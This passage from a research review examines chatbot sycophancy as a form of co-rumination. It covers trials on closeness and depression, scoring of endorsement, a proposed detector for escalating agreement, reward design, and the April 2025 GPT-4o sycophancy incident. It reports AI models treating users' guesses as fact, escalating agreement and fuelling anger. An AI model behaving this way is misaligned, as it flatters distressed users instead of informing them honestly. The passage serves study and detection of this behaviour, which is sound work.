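| Closeness rises | Yes. People felt increasingly understood, and more steeply so with the sycophantic chatbot |
| Distress rises | No. Affective well-being (how good or bad people generally feel) did not differ between the chatbots |
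| Closeness brings more problem talk | Unclear. People became more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, but the schedule set how often they talked to it |
| Harm comes from dwelling and endorsement, not disclosure | Partly. All three chatbot groups discussed personal matters, and those whose chatbot affirmed their views were less satisfied socially than the neutral group |

Rose found that co-rumination between friends was associated with closer friendships but more symptoms of depression and anxiety. This trial reproduced only the closeness. Participants were also less satisfied with other people, but that isn't a symptom of depression or anxiety.

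The neutral chatbot lacked validating language as well as agreement, so it was probably colder than a good listener would be. We can't tell from the trial whether the lower satisfaction in the last row came from the lack of endorsement of people's views or the lack of validation of their feelings. A fourth chatbot that told Hanna her anger was understandable but took no position on Ruth would have helped to separate the two.

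The trial also did not reproduce the repeated talk about one problem that defines co-rumination. Participants chose from a list of varied subjects, so Hanna might have discussed a friendship on Monday, her sleep on Wednesday and a favor she didn't want to do on Friday. Because the chat history was wiped, the chatbot couldn't build on a theory about Ruth from the week before. The trial lasted only three weeks, compared with six months for the 2007 friendship study. The absence of extra distress is therefore reassuring about varied advice over a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about someone who brings the same grievance to a chatbot every night for months.

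Memory by itself may matter less than expected. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. In one group the chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, in another it had a profile based on a questionnaire, and in the third it had neither. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information, although personalization did affect what they disclosed and how they felt about seeking advice.

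But Akbulut and colleagues also set a new topic each day, and they removed a behavior that would be central to co-rumination. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, they noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they instructed the model in every group not to do this. Memory might have had a larger effect if the chatbot had been free to escalate, because the chatbot would then have carried a heightened version of the problem into the next day's conversation.

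### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial with an ordinary chatbot, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

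Over the four weeks, participants on the whole became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time socializing. Every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes.

The comparison between topics is more informative because the topics were assigned at random. People assigned personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who chose freely (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), after controlling for initial loneliness and time with the chatbot. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5), although the comparison with co-rumination would lead us to expect more attachment. However, the personal topics were not always problems, since one daily prompt asked ChatGPT to help the user reflect on what they were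 most grateful for.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after controls for where they had started. However, the trial did not randomly assign how much time people spent. Everyone had the same minimum and chose whether to go beyond it, and average use ranged from about 1 minute a day to almost 28. A bad month could therefore have caused both the loneliness and the longer conversations.

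The researchers didn't vary how sycophantic ChatGPT was, and depression wasn't one of their four main outcomes. The trial is therefore better evidence of the effects of talking to a chatbot about oneself than of the effects of agreement.

### Trials that measured depression and anxiety

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and measured symptoms of depression and anxiety with a questionnaire before and after. Some versions of the chatbot were cold and formal, and others were designed to seek a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences of their own and gradually disclosed more about themselves. They imitated the personal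 disclosures that a friend would contribute to a conversation and a chatbot normally doesn't, though they were not designed to agree with everything.

The researchers combined depression, anxiety and general well-being into one score for emotional health. The eager chatbots had no effect on this score compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The interval rules out all but very small effects on the average person. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made no difference either.

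The subject of the conversations did make a small difference. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and others to debate British policy. After a month, the first group had slightly worse emotional health than the second (−0.06 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person from the first group would be worse off than one from the second about 52% of the time.

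This looks like a faint sign of co-rumination, but the emotional conversations may not have done any harm. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and filled in the same questionnaires a month later. Compared with them, people who discussed emotional topics every weekday were no worse off, and people who debated policy were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed out on a benefit. However, they didn't assign people to the two studies at random, and it isn't clear why debating policy would make people feel better.

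Their results on closeness differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, and the decline was steeper with the more eager versions. But they also became sadder about the conversations ending, especially in the last week. About 23% grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less and less. The researchers consider this pattern an early sign of dependence, and estimate that it would affect one additional person for every 23 who used an eager chatbot instead of a cold one.

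So closeness to a chatbot doesn't reliably grow with use. The results may differ because the two teams used different models and asked somewhat different questions, and because half of the British participants were discussing policy. A chatbot that takes the user's side may also keep its appeal longer than one that talks about its own invented life. Testing this would require a trial that varied both behaviors.

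Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, also measured depression as an outcome. They recruited 185 adults and assigned them to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This design could show whether ChatGPT affects depression, which the MIT and OpenAI trial could not. But with about 60 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, far larger than any effect on emotional health in the British trial. The trial also didn't vary sycophancy.

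As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have assigned people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and then measured rumination. This is the most obvious gap in the evidence, and it would be easy to fill. Ibrahim and colleagues could have added a short rumination questionnaire to their weekly survey.

### Chatbots that reframe the problem

The comparison with co-rumination also predicts that people should fare better with a chatbot that helps them reframe a problem. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot that used cognitive reappraisal, the psychological term for reframing, on 254 adults who had been through a breakup. One group filled in a survey and then had a single session with the chatbot, while the other only filled in the survey.

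The people who had talked to the chatbot were less distressed about the breakup a week later, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. This is one of the few trials in which everyone brought the same kind of real, painful problem. It suggests that talking to a chatbot about such a problem does not necessarily make it worse.

The experiment doesn't show that reframing was what helped. The control group had nobody to talk to, so simply telling the story might have done as much good. People who receive a treatment also tend to expect improvement and report it. A better comparison for our purposes would be a second chatbot that sympathized with the user and agreed that the former partner had behaved badly.

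*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of the well-being app Flourish. By the end, people with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations), and their loneliness had fallen faster. They used the app about three and a half days a week. Regular chatbot use can evidently accompany better mood over more than a month, at least when the developers built the chatbot for that purpose.

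### A supportive chatbot and a stranger

Talking to a supportive chatbot may be better for users than being alone, but worse than talking to another person. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared all three situations in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. They studied 296 students in their first semester of university. Every day for two weeks, some texted another first-year student picked at random, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

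Sam was designed to be a good listener, with instructions that drew on research into what makes relationships work. Yet only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. According to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia summary, chatting with Sam was no more effective than writing one sentence in a journal.

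The students with Sam may still have enjoyed the conversations. Li told 404 Media that people report feeling better when researchers ask them right after they talk to an AI. A developer who relied on such ratings would conclude that Sam worked.

The trial's conditions probably favored the human partner. Two new students who know hardly anyone have a lot in common, and each can hope to make a friend. A middle-aged man texting a random stranger might benefit less. The result also concerns loneliness rather than depression, and an unhappy human partner could have passed on some of their unhappiness, which Sam could not. Even so, part of the difference may be that Sam had no troubles for the students to listen to.

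### Where people turn next time

A chatbot could harm users without making them feel worse if it gradually replaced people who would have been better company. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how one experience of support affects the next choice. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation.

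Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices or experiences steer later ones.

About 68% of the people assigned to the AI had already wanted an AI before the conversation, so talking to it raised the share by only about 2 percentage points. Among those assigned to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore arose because talking to a stranger went better than people had feared, and in particular because they found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected. The experiments are at least as much evidence that talking to a person can increase people's interest in human conversation as that talking to an AI reduces it.

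The evidence for a shift towards AI is stronger over a month. Shi and colleagues analyzed answers from the 981 participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to do so with a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
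|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The personal conversations seem to have changed people's preferences, since people who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT every day hardly changed theirs. This fits the prediction that closeness leads to more problem talk. In the same trial, however, people assigned personal topics became less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. The personal-topic group may have come to see ChatGPT as a reasonable place to take a problem without feeling that they needed it.

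Few of these people had set out to find a confidant. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support often begins as a by-product of some other task. Hanna might ask a chatbot to help word an apology to Ruth, mention how guilty she feels, and get a kind answer. The researchers expect the pull toward a chatbot to be stronger than toward a friend, because a chatbot is available at any hour and never tired. This is plausible, but the trial could not test it because no group spent the month confiding in a friend instead.

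Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end of the study, with the odds about doubling for each additional standard deviation of validation. This link could exist even if validation had no effect, because people who confide more give a chatbot more feelings to validate and may have been growing more favorable to AI anyway. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence of an effect because it assigned affirmation at random and found a similar shift in whom people wanted to ask.

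These are all stated preferences, however. Neither team recorded whom people went to with their next problem. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Participants may have added the chatbot to their existing confidants, or they may have kept seeing their friends but told them less.

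## Detecting escalating agreement in a conversation

People in these trials tended to like sycophantic chatbots and feel understood by them, so developers can't rely on users to complain when a conversation goes wrong. Developers need to find escalating agreement in the transcript. Researchers can score several kinds of support in a single reply, though even trained raters often disagree about endorsement. Scoring how a whole conversation develops is harder, and acting on the scores means accepting false alarms and some loss of privacy.

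### Comfort, reframing and endorsement

In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues present the most detailed scoring scheme for a supportive reply. They defined nine behaviors with a clinical psychologist. For each one, a rater decides whether the reply contains it and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4. They then sorted the nine behaviors into three groups, using a statistical analysis of which ones tend to occur together.

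| Group | Behaviors | Example in a reply to Hanna |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | It makes sense that you're hurt |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining some general psychology, disputing the person's view of who is to blame | Ruth may really have had to work |
| Endorse | Treating guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing about who is to blame, raising the emotional intensity | Ruth cancelled because she doesn't care |

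Endorse scores were almost unrelated to Soothe scores (a correlation of 0.04) and weakly related to Reframe scores (−0.10). A comforting reply was therefore hardly more likely than any other to take the user's side.

The researchers collected 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the roughly 9,000 replies. Each Soothe behavior appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, each Reframe behavior in 68% to 85% and each Endorse behavior in 19% to 40%.

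The table shows how the two roles changed the scores, in standard deviations, compared with no instructions.

| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

These shifts are modest, but they show that a model can comfort more while endorsing less. Differences in length don't explain the gap in endorsement between the two roles, because the gap grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 when the researchers adjusted for length.

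The share of replies that treated a guess about motives or outcomes as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the "friend" than for the "therapist", and the share that agreed about blame was 7 points higher. The two roles didn't reliably differ in how often they raised the emotional intensity, so a detector that looked for dramatic language would miss most of the gap between the roles.

Flattery is also a poor guide to how much a model agrees with the user. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports scores for 175 replies at seven levels of sycophancy. The average score for overt flattery rose from 0 at the lowest level to the maximum of 4 at the top three. The score for conforming to the user's beliefs peaked at only 1.68 at the fifth level and fell to 0.96 at the top two.

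Replies to venting posts scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on Endorse than replies to posts seeking advice. Adjusting for length, topic, conflict and negative emotion reduced the difference to 0.23. Someone like Hanna, who mostly wants to say how angry she is, may get more endorsement than someone who asks what to do. Chi and colleagues scored only first replies and did not measure anyone's mood afterward, so their results can't show whether endorsement grows over a conversation or makes people feel worse.

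### Who notices endorsement

To check the LLM judges, two people from a university's professional counseling program independently scored 60 of the replies. The table shows how well the raters agreed, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
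| Claude Sonnet 5 and the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The 95% interval for the trained raters' agreement on Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement may be little better than chance. The judges' higher figures don't mean they are better than the trained raters, because averaging two people's scores removes some of each person's quirks. The two judges agreed well with each other on Endorse (0.75), but the researchers acknowledge that language models can share blind spots.

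Untrained people did much worse. The researchers gave 94 American adults a simplified version of the scoring scheme and asked each to read one post with its three replies. Both trained raters had marked an Endorse behavior as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the untrained raters noticed it in 18 of these, or 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). Where both trained raters had marked an Endorse behavior as absent, the untrained raters agreed in 86% of instances.

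They also rated the "friend" and the "therapist" about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. So a company that asked only whether replies were helpful would learn little about how much the replies endorsed. However, the raters were reading about other people's troubles. Hanna knows more about Ruth than the raters would, which might help her spot an unfounded claim, but she also has more reason to welcome it.

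Validation is also difficult to score. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, cut Reddit posts into fragments, sent the fragments one at a time to two small models, and had a language model code more than 6,200 replies. Two people who checked the coding had an agreement of 0.16 on "validation", and the language model applied the label more often than either of them. The label is defined as affirming someone's perspective as reasonable, which could cover both Hanna's anger and her theory about Ruth. That ambiguity may explain some of the disagreement.

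People find it somewhat easier to agree on when a reply should validate feelings. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked three native speakers about each of 200 remarks in English or Japanese and found moderate agreement (0.448). Half of these remarks are labeled in the dataset as needing validation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, recommended validation for nearly all of them and was right about 50% of the time, no better than always recommending it. A model with this bias would, as a judge, approve of almost any soothing reply.

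### A proposal for coding co-rumination

A detector for co-rumination with a chatbot would need to code rehashing as well as endorsement. The 28 codes Moore and colleagues applied to chat logs don't cover rehashing, and the scales Pulipaka and colleagues used for multi-turn tests measure sycophancy and validation. But psychologists have coded co-rumination in transcripts of conversations between people, and their codes could be a starting point.

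In *A Measurement and Prospective Study of Co-Rumination in Parent-Adolescent Conversations*, Abel (2021) adapted codes from Rose's observations of friends. Two hundred American teenagers and their mothers talked about a tornado they had lived through about five years earlier. Two coders scored every conversation from 0 to 5 for rehashing, speculating, encouraging problem talk and dwelling on bad feelings. For example, a pair scored at least 4 for rehashing only if they brought up the same problem in response to two or more of the interviewer's five prompts.

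The table shows a proposed adaptation of these codes to chatbots, with endorsement added. No one appears to have tested this combination. The reliability figures come from the codes' original settings. A figure of 1 would mean that two raters always gave the same score.

| Proposed code | What to mark in a chatbot's reply | Reliability of the existing code |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the same problem | Goes back over a problem without adding anything new | 0.78 (Abel, parents and teenagers) |
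| Speculation | Guesses at causes, motives or bad consequences | 0.78 (Abel) |
| Dwelling on feelings | Intensifies a bad feeling or keeps the conversation on it | 0.76 (Abel) |
| Encouragement to go on | Asks for more, or reopens a subject the user had left | 0.84 (Abel) |
| Endorsement | Treats an unproven interpretation or accusation as settled | 0.40 (Chi and colleagues, first replies to posts) |

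Endorsement replaces one of Rose's five features, talking about problems extensively, which a computer can measure by counting messages. The amount of talk is also a poor sign of harm by itself. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* found that intense co-rumination was associated with more symptoms, but having more confidants was not.

Abel's codes would need changes before anyone used them on chatbots. The code for speculation also covers solving the problem and learning from it, so a chatbot that helped Hanna plan an apology could score as high as one that guessed at Ruth's motives. A pair can also get the middle score for dwelling because of a remark such as "Yes, that was scary", which only validates a feeling.

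Abel's coders also gave each pair one score for a whole conversation, which lasted under four minutes on average. A developer would need a score for every message, and separate scores for the user and the chatbot, because the developer can change only the chatbot's behavior. *It takes two to co-ruminate* shows that each partner can be scored separately over time, though the friends in that study rated themselves.

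Even reliable codes might not transfer from conversations between people to conversations with chatbots. In *Co-rumination With Parents and Friends*, Miller-Slough and Dunsmore (2021) observed 30 teenagers talking to a parent and to a close friend, and found that co-rumination had different features in the two relationships. To validate the proposed codes, researchers would have to apply them to real chatbot conversations and check whether the scores predict how users feel days or weeks later.

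Until then, adding the five codes into one total would be unwise, because *An observational study of co-rumination in adolescent friendships* found that only dwelling on bad feelings was associated with internalizing symptoms. A conversation that scores high on encouragement alone may just be long and friendly. But separating the codes won't be easy, since Abel's four correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.73.

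### Why the course matters as well as the average

Suppose a judge scores endorsement in each reply on a simple scale:

- 0 means none.
- 1 means hedged agreement with the user's interpretation.
- 2 means stating the interpretation as fact.
- 3 means building a verdict on someone's character, or advice to act, on top of it.

Hanna's chatbot would score 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, starting with sympathy and ending with advice to step back from the friendship. Another chatbot might have the same average score, 1.4, with scores of 2, 1, 1, 1, 2.

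To measure the trend, fit a straight line through the scores. Its slope is

slope = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*s* − *s̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *t* is the number of the reply, *s* is its score, and *t̄* and *s̄* are the averages. With five replies, this means multiplying the scores by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, adding up the results and dividing by 10. Hanna's chatbot has a slope of (0 − 1 + 0 + 2 + 6)/10 = 0.7 points per reply. The other has a slope of (−4 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/10 = 0. A developer who compared only the averages would see no difference between a chatbot that was escalating and one that wasn't.

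The slope can mislead too. A chatbot that scored the maximum of 3 in every reply would have a slope of zero. In the Portuguese-language tests by Nogueira and colleagues, models drifted toward the user's side in 51.0% of conversations when the user asked for their opinion, and in 36.3% when the user argued a case. Yet models were more sycophantic overall when the user argued. They often conceded in their first reply, which left less to concede later. A detector should therefore report the average and highest scores along with the slope.

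Over only five replies, scoring errors can easily look like a trend. If the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the slope has a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32. About 1.3% of conversations with no real trend (13,000 in a million) would then appear to rise by 0.7 or more per reply. Over twenty replies, the standard error falls to 0.04, so a much smaller rise would be detectable.

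As in the controlled tests, either the model or the user may have caused a real rise in agreement. *BeliefShift* (2026) introduces a score meant to separate opinion change caused by the model from the user's own changes of mind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) avoids the problem by giving every model the same prepared context and final message, so that the user can't react differently to different models. A developer could similarly test a flagged conversation by resending Hanna's last message to the model after a neutral history.

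### When agreement or comfort is right

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classifies a model's reply as genuine agreement if it agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 6, and as sycophantic if it agrees with a user who says 5. A detector can tell these apart only if it has the right answer, and a quarrel between friends may not have one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore argues that sycophancy requires more than agreement: the user must give a cue, the model must shift toward the user, and the model's judgment must get worse as a result.

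New evidence can also justify a change of mind. Suppose Hanna's fourth message quotes a text in which Ruth admits that she went to a concert instead of working. The chatbot should agree that work was an excuse, and its agreement score should rise. *BayesBench* (2026) handles such cases by revealing the facts of a dispute gradually. At each point, a grader records whether the facts so far support the reply's framing, and no reply counts as sycophantic by itself. This is a sensible precaution, since models echoed the narrator's framing in 41% to 99% of replies.

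A practical version for ordinary conversations would require the judge to quote the user's message that supports each claim the chatbot endorsed. Ruth's text about the concert would count as support, but Hanna's statement that she just knows Ruth was lying would not, however often she repeated it. This would distinguish a chatbot that responds to facts from one that responds to insistence, though it still wouldn't protect against a user who leaves out half the story.

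Grief poses a different problem because there may be no claim to dispute. A man whose wife has died may tell a chatbot about her last week every night for a month. He returns to the same subject and dwells on his feelings, so he would score high on two of the proposed codes. Suggesting another way to look at her death could be cruel. Abel cites a study of children who had lived through a tornado in Joplin, Missouri. In that study, children whose mothers validated and acknowledged their feelings more had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress about a year later.

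For the widower, the detector should check what the chatbot adds. The scheme by Chi and colleagues separates calming someone from raising the emotional intensity. A reply that acknowledges his sadness and tells him he needn't sort anything out tonight is calming. One that says he will never be happy again intensifies the sadness and states a prediction as fact. The calming reply could still be right on the thirtieth night, although by then a good listener might also ask whether he has anyone to talk to.

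When a user has been wronged, agreement can be appropriate. If a woman writes that her partner hit her, a chatbot should say plainly that this was wrong. Raters would correctly mark that as agreement about blame, because the scoring scheme requires them to describe a reply without judging whether it was appropriate. A developer who treated every high Endorse score as a failure could end up with a chatbot that makes excuses for the partner. Chi and colleagues make the same distinction, and recommend asking whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled. In this example, a chatbot can condemn the violence without guessing at the partner's reasons or whether he planned it.

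### Patterns across several sessions

A detector that restarts with every conversation can miss a steady rise in agreement. Suppose Hanna has three short conversations about Ruth in a week, and the chatbot's replies score 0, 0, 0 for agreement on Monday, 1, 1, 1 on Wednesday and 2, 2, 2 on Friday. The slope within each conversation is zero, so the rise appears only when the conversations are compared.

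A user with depression symptoms may look ordinary in any one message, as Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, but a longer record can reveal differences. They collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who also filled in a depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of conversations about mental health (5.7%, compared with 3.1% for the rest) and problems with other people (4.4%, compared with 2.2%). They also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. and had more months in which these subjects came up unusually often.

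ChatGPT agreed uncritically slightly more often with people who had more symptoms, but this difference was not robust after the researchers adjusted for topic, model, timing and personal characteristics. The history was therefore more informative about what people brought to ChatGPT than about how it responded to them. The researchers measured symptoms only once, so they couldn't tell whether the conversations affected mood.

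A chatbot's memory can also carry endorsement from one session to the next. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a test in which a judge finds a user's claim in what the agent stored after the first chat, then checks how it affects answers to later questions that don't ask for agreement. In one type of failure, the agent stores the claim without recording who made it. In Hanna's case, "Hanna thinks Ruth is selfish" would become "Ruth is selfish", and the chatbot could then treat Hanna's guess as background knowledge when she asks whom to invite to her birthday. A developer can look for this in the stored notes without rereading every conversation.

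### False alarms and privacy

Most conversations don't contain rumination, so even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) reports rumination in 5 of 38 users of a well-being chatbot, and in less than 1% of their messages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are ruminative, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise 585 alarms, 495 of them false. Requiring a pattern over several messages would cut the false alarms, but the detector would then miss some users and flag others later.

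Predicting depression from people's histories is harder still. The best model that Sehgal and colleagues trained on the language of the conversations found 48.7% of the people with at least moderate symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34.1% had such symptoms, compared with 25% if people were picked at random. In a group like their 766 participants, the model would flag about 279 people, of whom about 95 would have such symptoms, and would miss another 100 who had them. The researchers conclude that this is far too weak to justify screening people silently.

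Escalating agreement is easier to detect, because a detector can score the chatbot's words without diagnosing the user. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what it triggers. If the chatbot only mentions that Ruth may have had to work, Hanna loses little. If it interrupts her with a crisis hotline number, she may feel that the chatbot wasn't listening, and she may later ignore the number when she needs it.

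Following users across sessions puts their privacy at risk even when the detector is accurate. A company would have to keep and analyze people's most private conversations, and the results could leak or be used for other purposes, such as advertising. Storing only the scores would reduce the risk, but a record that someone dwelt on a bad feeling for fourteen nights in a row is itself sensitive. People who know about such a record may also confide less, including those with no one else to tell.

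Sehgal and colleagues suggest gentler measures, such as an optional summary of the themes a user keeps coming back to. Hanna could then see that she had asked about Ruth on nine evenings, and decide for herself whether that was too many. Developers can also use a detector to compare versions of a model on simulated conversations or ones users have agreed to share. This doesn't require tracking individuals, and scoring errors matter less. If a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both versions, a large difference in their average slopes is still informative, even when the score for any one conversation is not.

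## Training and design changes against escalating agreement

Developers can try to train escalating agreement out of a model or interrupt it during a conversation. Training is hard because the usual methods reward replies one at a time and sycophancy can enter a model through data that looks harmless. Interruptions have worked in tests, but the users in those tests were simulated or sent only one message.

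### Why rating single replies can favor escalation

Suppose raters score each of a chatbot's replies to Hanna from 0 to 1. (The numbers here are invented.) A reply that endorses her latest view of Ruth earns 0.8, and a reply that reframes the situation earns 0.7. Over ten replies, endorsing earns 8 points and reframing earns 7, so training makes endorsement more likely.

This can produce escalation even if no rater wants it. Raters judge each reply against Hanna's latest message, and her fourth message is harsher about Ruth than her first. A chatbot that endorses whatever she said last will endorse something stronger each time, but each step looks small to a rater who sees only that exchange.

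Now add a term for how Hanna is doing when the conversation ends:

total = sum of the ratings + value of the user's state at the end

If reframing leaves her better off by an amount worth 2 points, it scores 9 to endorsing's 8. Without this term, training on whole conversations would still favor endorsing, because its ten ratings add up to more. The term also has to be large enough to outweigh endorsing's advantage in ratings, which grows by 0.1 with every reply.

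| Replies in the conversation | Endorsing | Reframing, ratings only | Reframing, with 2 points for the end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 30 | 24 | 21 | 23 |

A fixed bonus therefore stops working in long conversations, where agreement has the most time to escalate. Averaging the ratings instead of summing them would solve this.

The end state is much harder to measure because Hanna usually just closes the app. If the company asks how she feels at that moment, endorsing replies may again score best, since people in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. The company would learn more from a depression questionnaire a month later, but by then she may have had thirty more conversations and made up with Ruth, and the company couldn't tell which replies had helped. The questionnaire also wouldn't measure how Ruth is doing.

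Averages over many users are more practical. A company would need about 6,300 people per version to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health between two versions of a model. Few universities could run a study that large, but 6,300 people is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. A follow-up questionnaire could help a company decide which version to release, even though the answers are far too noisy to use as a reward for individual conversations.

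### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings of replies probably contributed to sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people and also fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

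Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy specifically. It released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

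OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The invented example has much the same fault. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the effect of each change separately, so the thumbs-up ratings probably contributed, but this has not been proven. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

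OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over bad behavior even when users liked the new version. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It didn't say whether the new tests would cover whole conversations, and a test of single replies would miss most of the escalating agreement.

The company also planned to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily. This should be better than a thumbs-up, but satisfaction is not the same as well-being. The girls who co-ruminated in the 2007 study grew happier with their friendships while their symptoms rose.

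Developers can also penalize sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites an account of the GPT-4o withdrawal that also describes a training reward aimed at sycophancy. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes an automated agent that fine-tunes a model to fix safety failures, including sycophancy. The agent proposes hypotheses about when the model fails, trains the model on some and keeps others for testing. This guards against the model learning to resist only the kinds of pressure used in training. To test for escalating agreement, the held-out cases would need to include longer conversations than those in training.

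### Training a model to be warm

Developers often want chatbots to be friendly, but training them to be warmer can make them more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language but the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers.

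The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. This gap widened to 11 points when the question included a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, even without a stated belief.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so the damage probably came from the warmth rather than the retraining itself. The warm models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those could easily miss the problem.

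The finding about sadness is relevant to long conversations about a problem because someone like Hanna may become more upset as she goes on. However, these tests used single factual questions. The warm style also combined empathy, informality and validation, so the tests don't show whether validating feelings alone would raise errors. The balanced prompt in FIGS reduced sycophancy without making models colder, which suggests that warmth and sycophancy can be separated.

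### Sycophancy in neutral data

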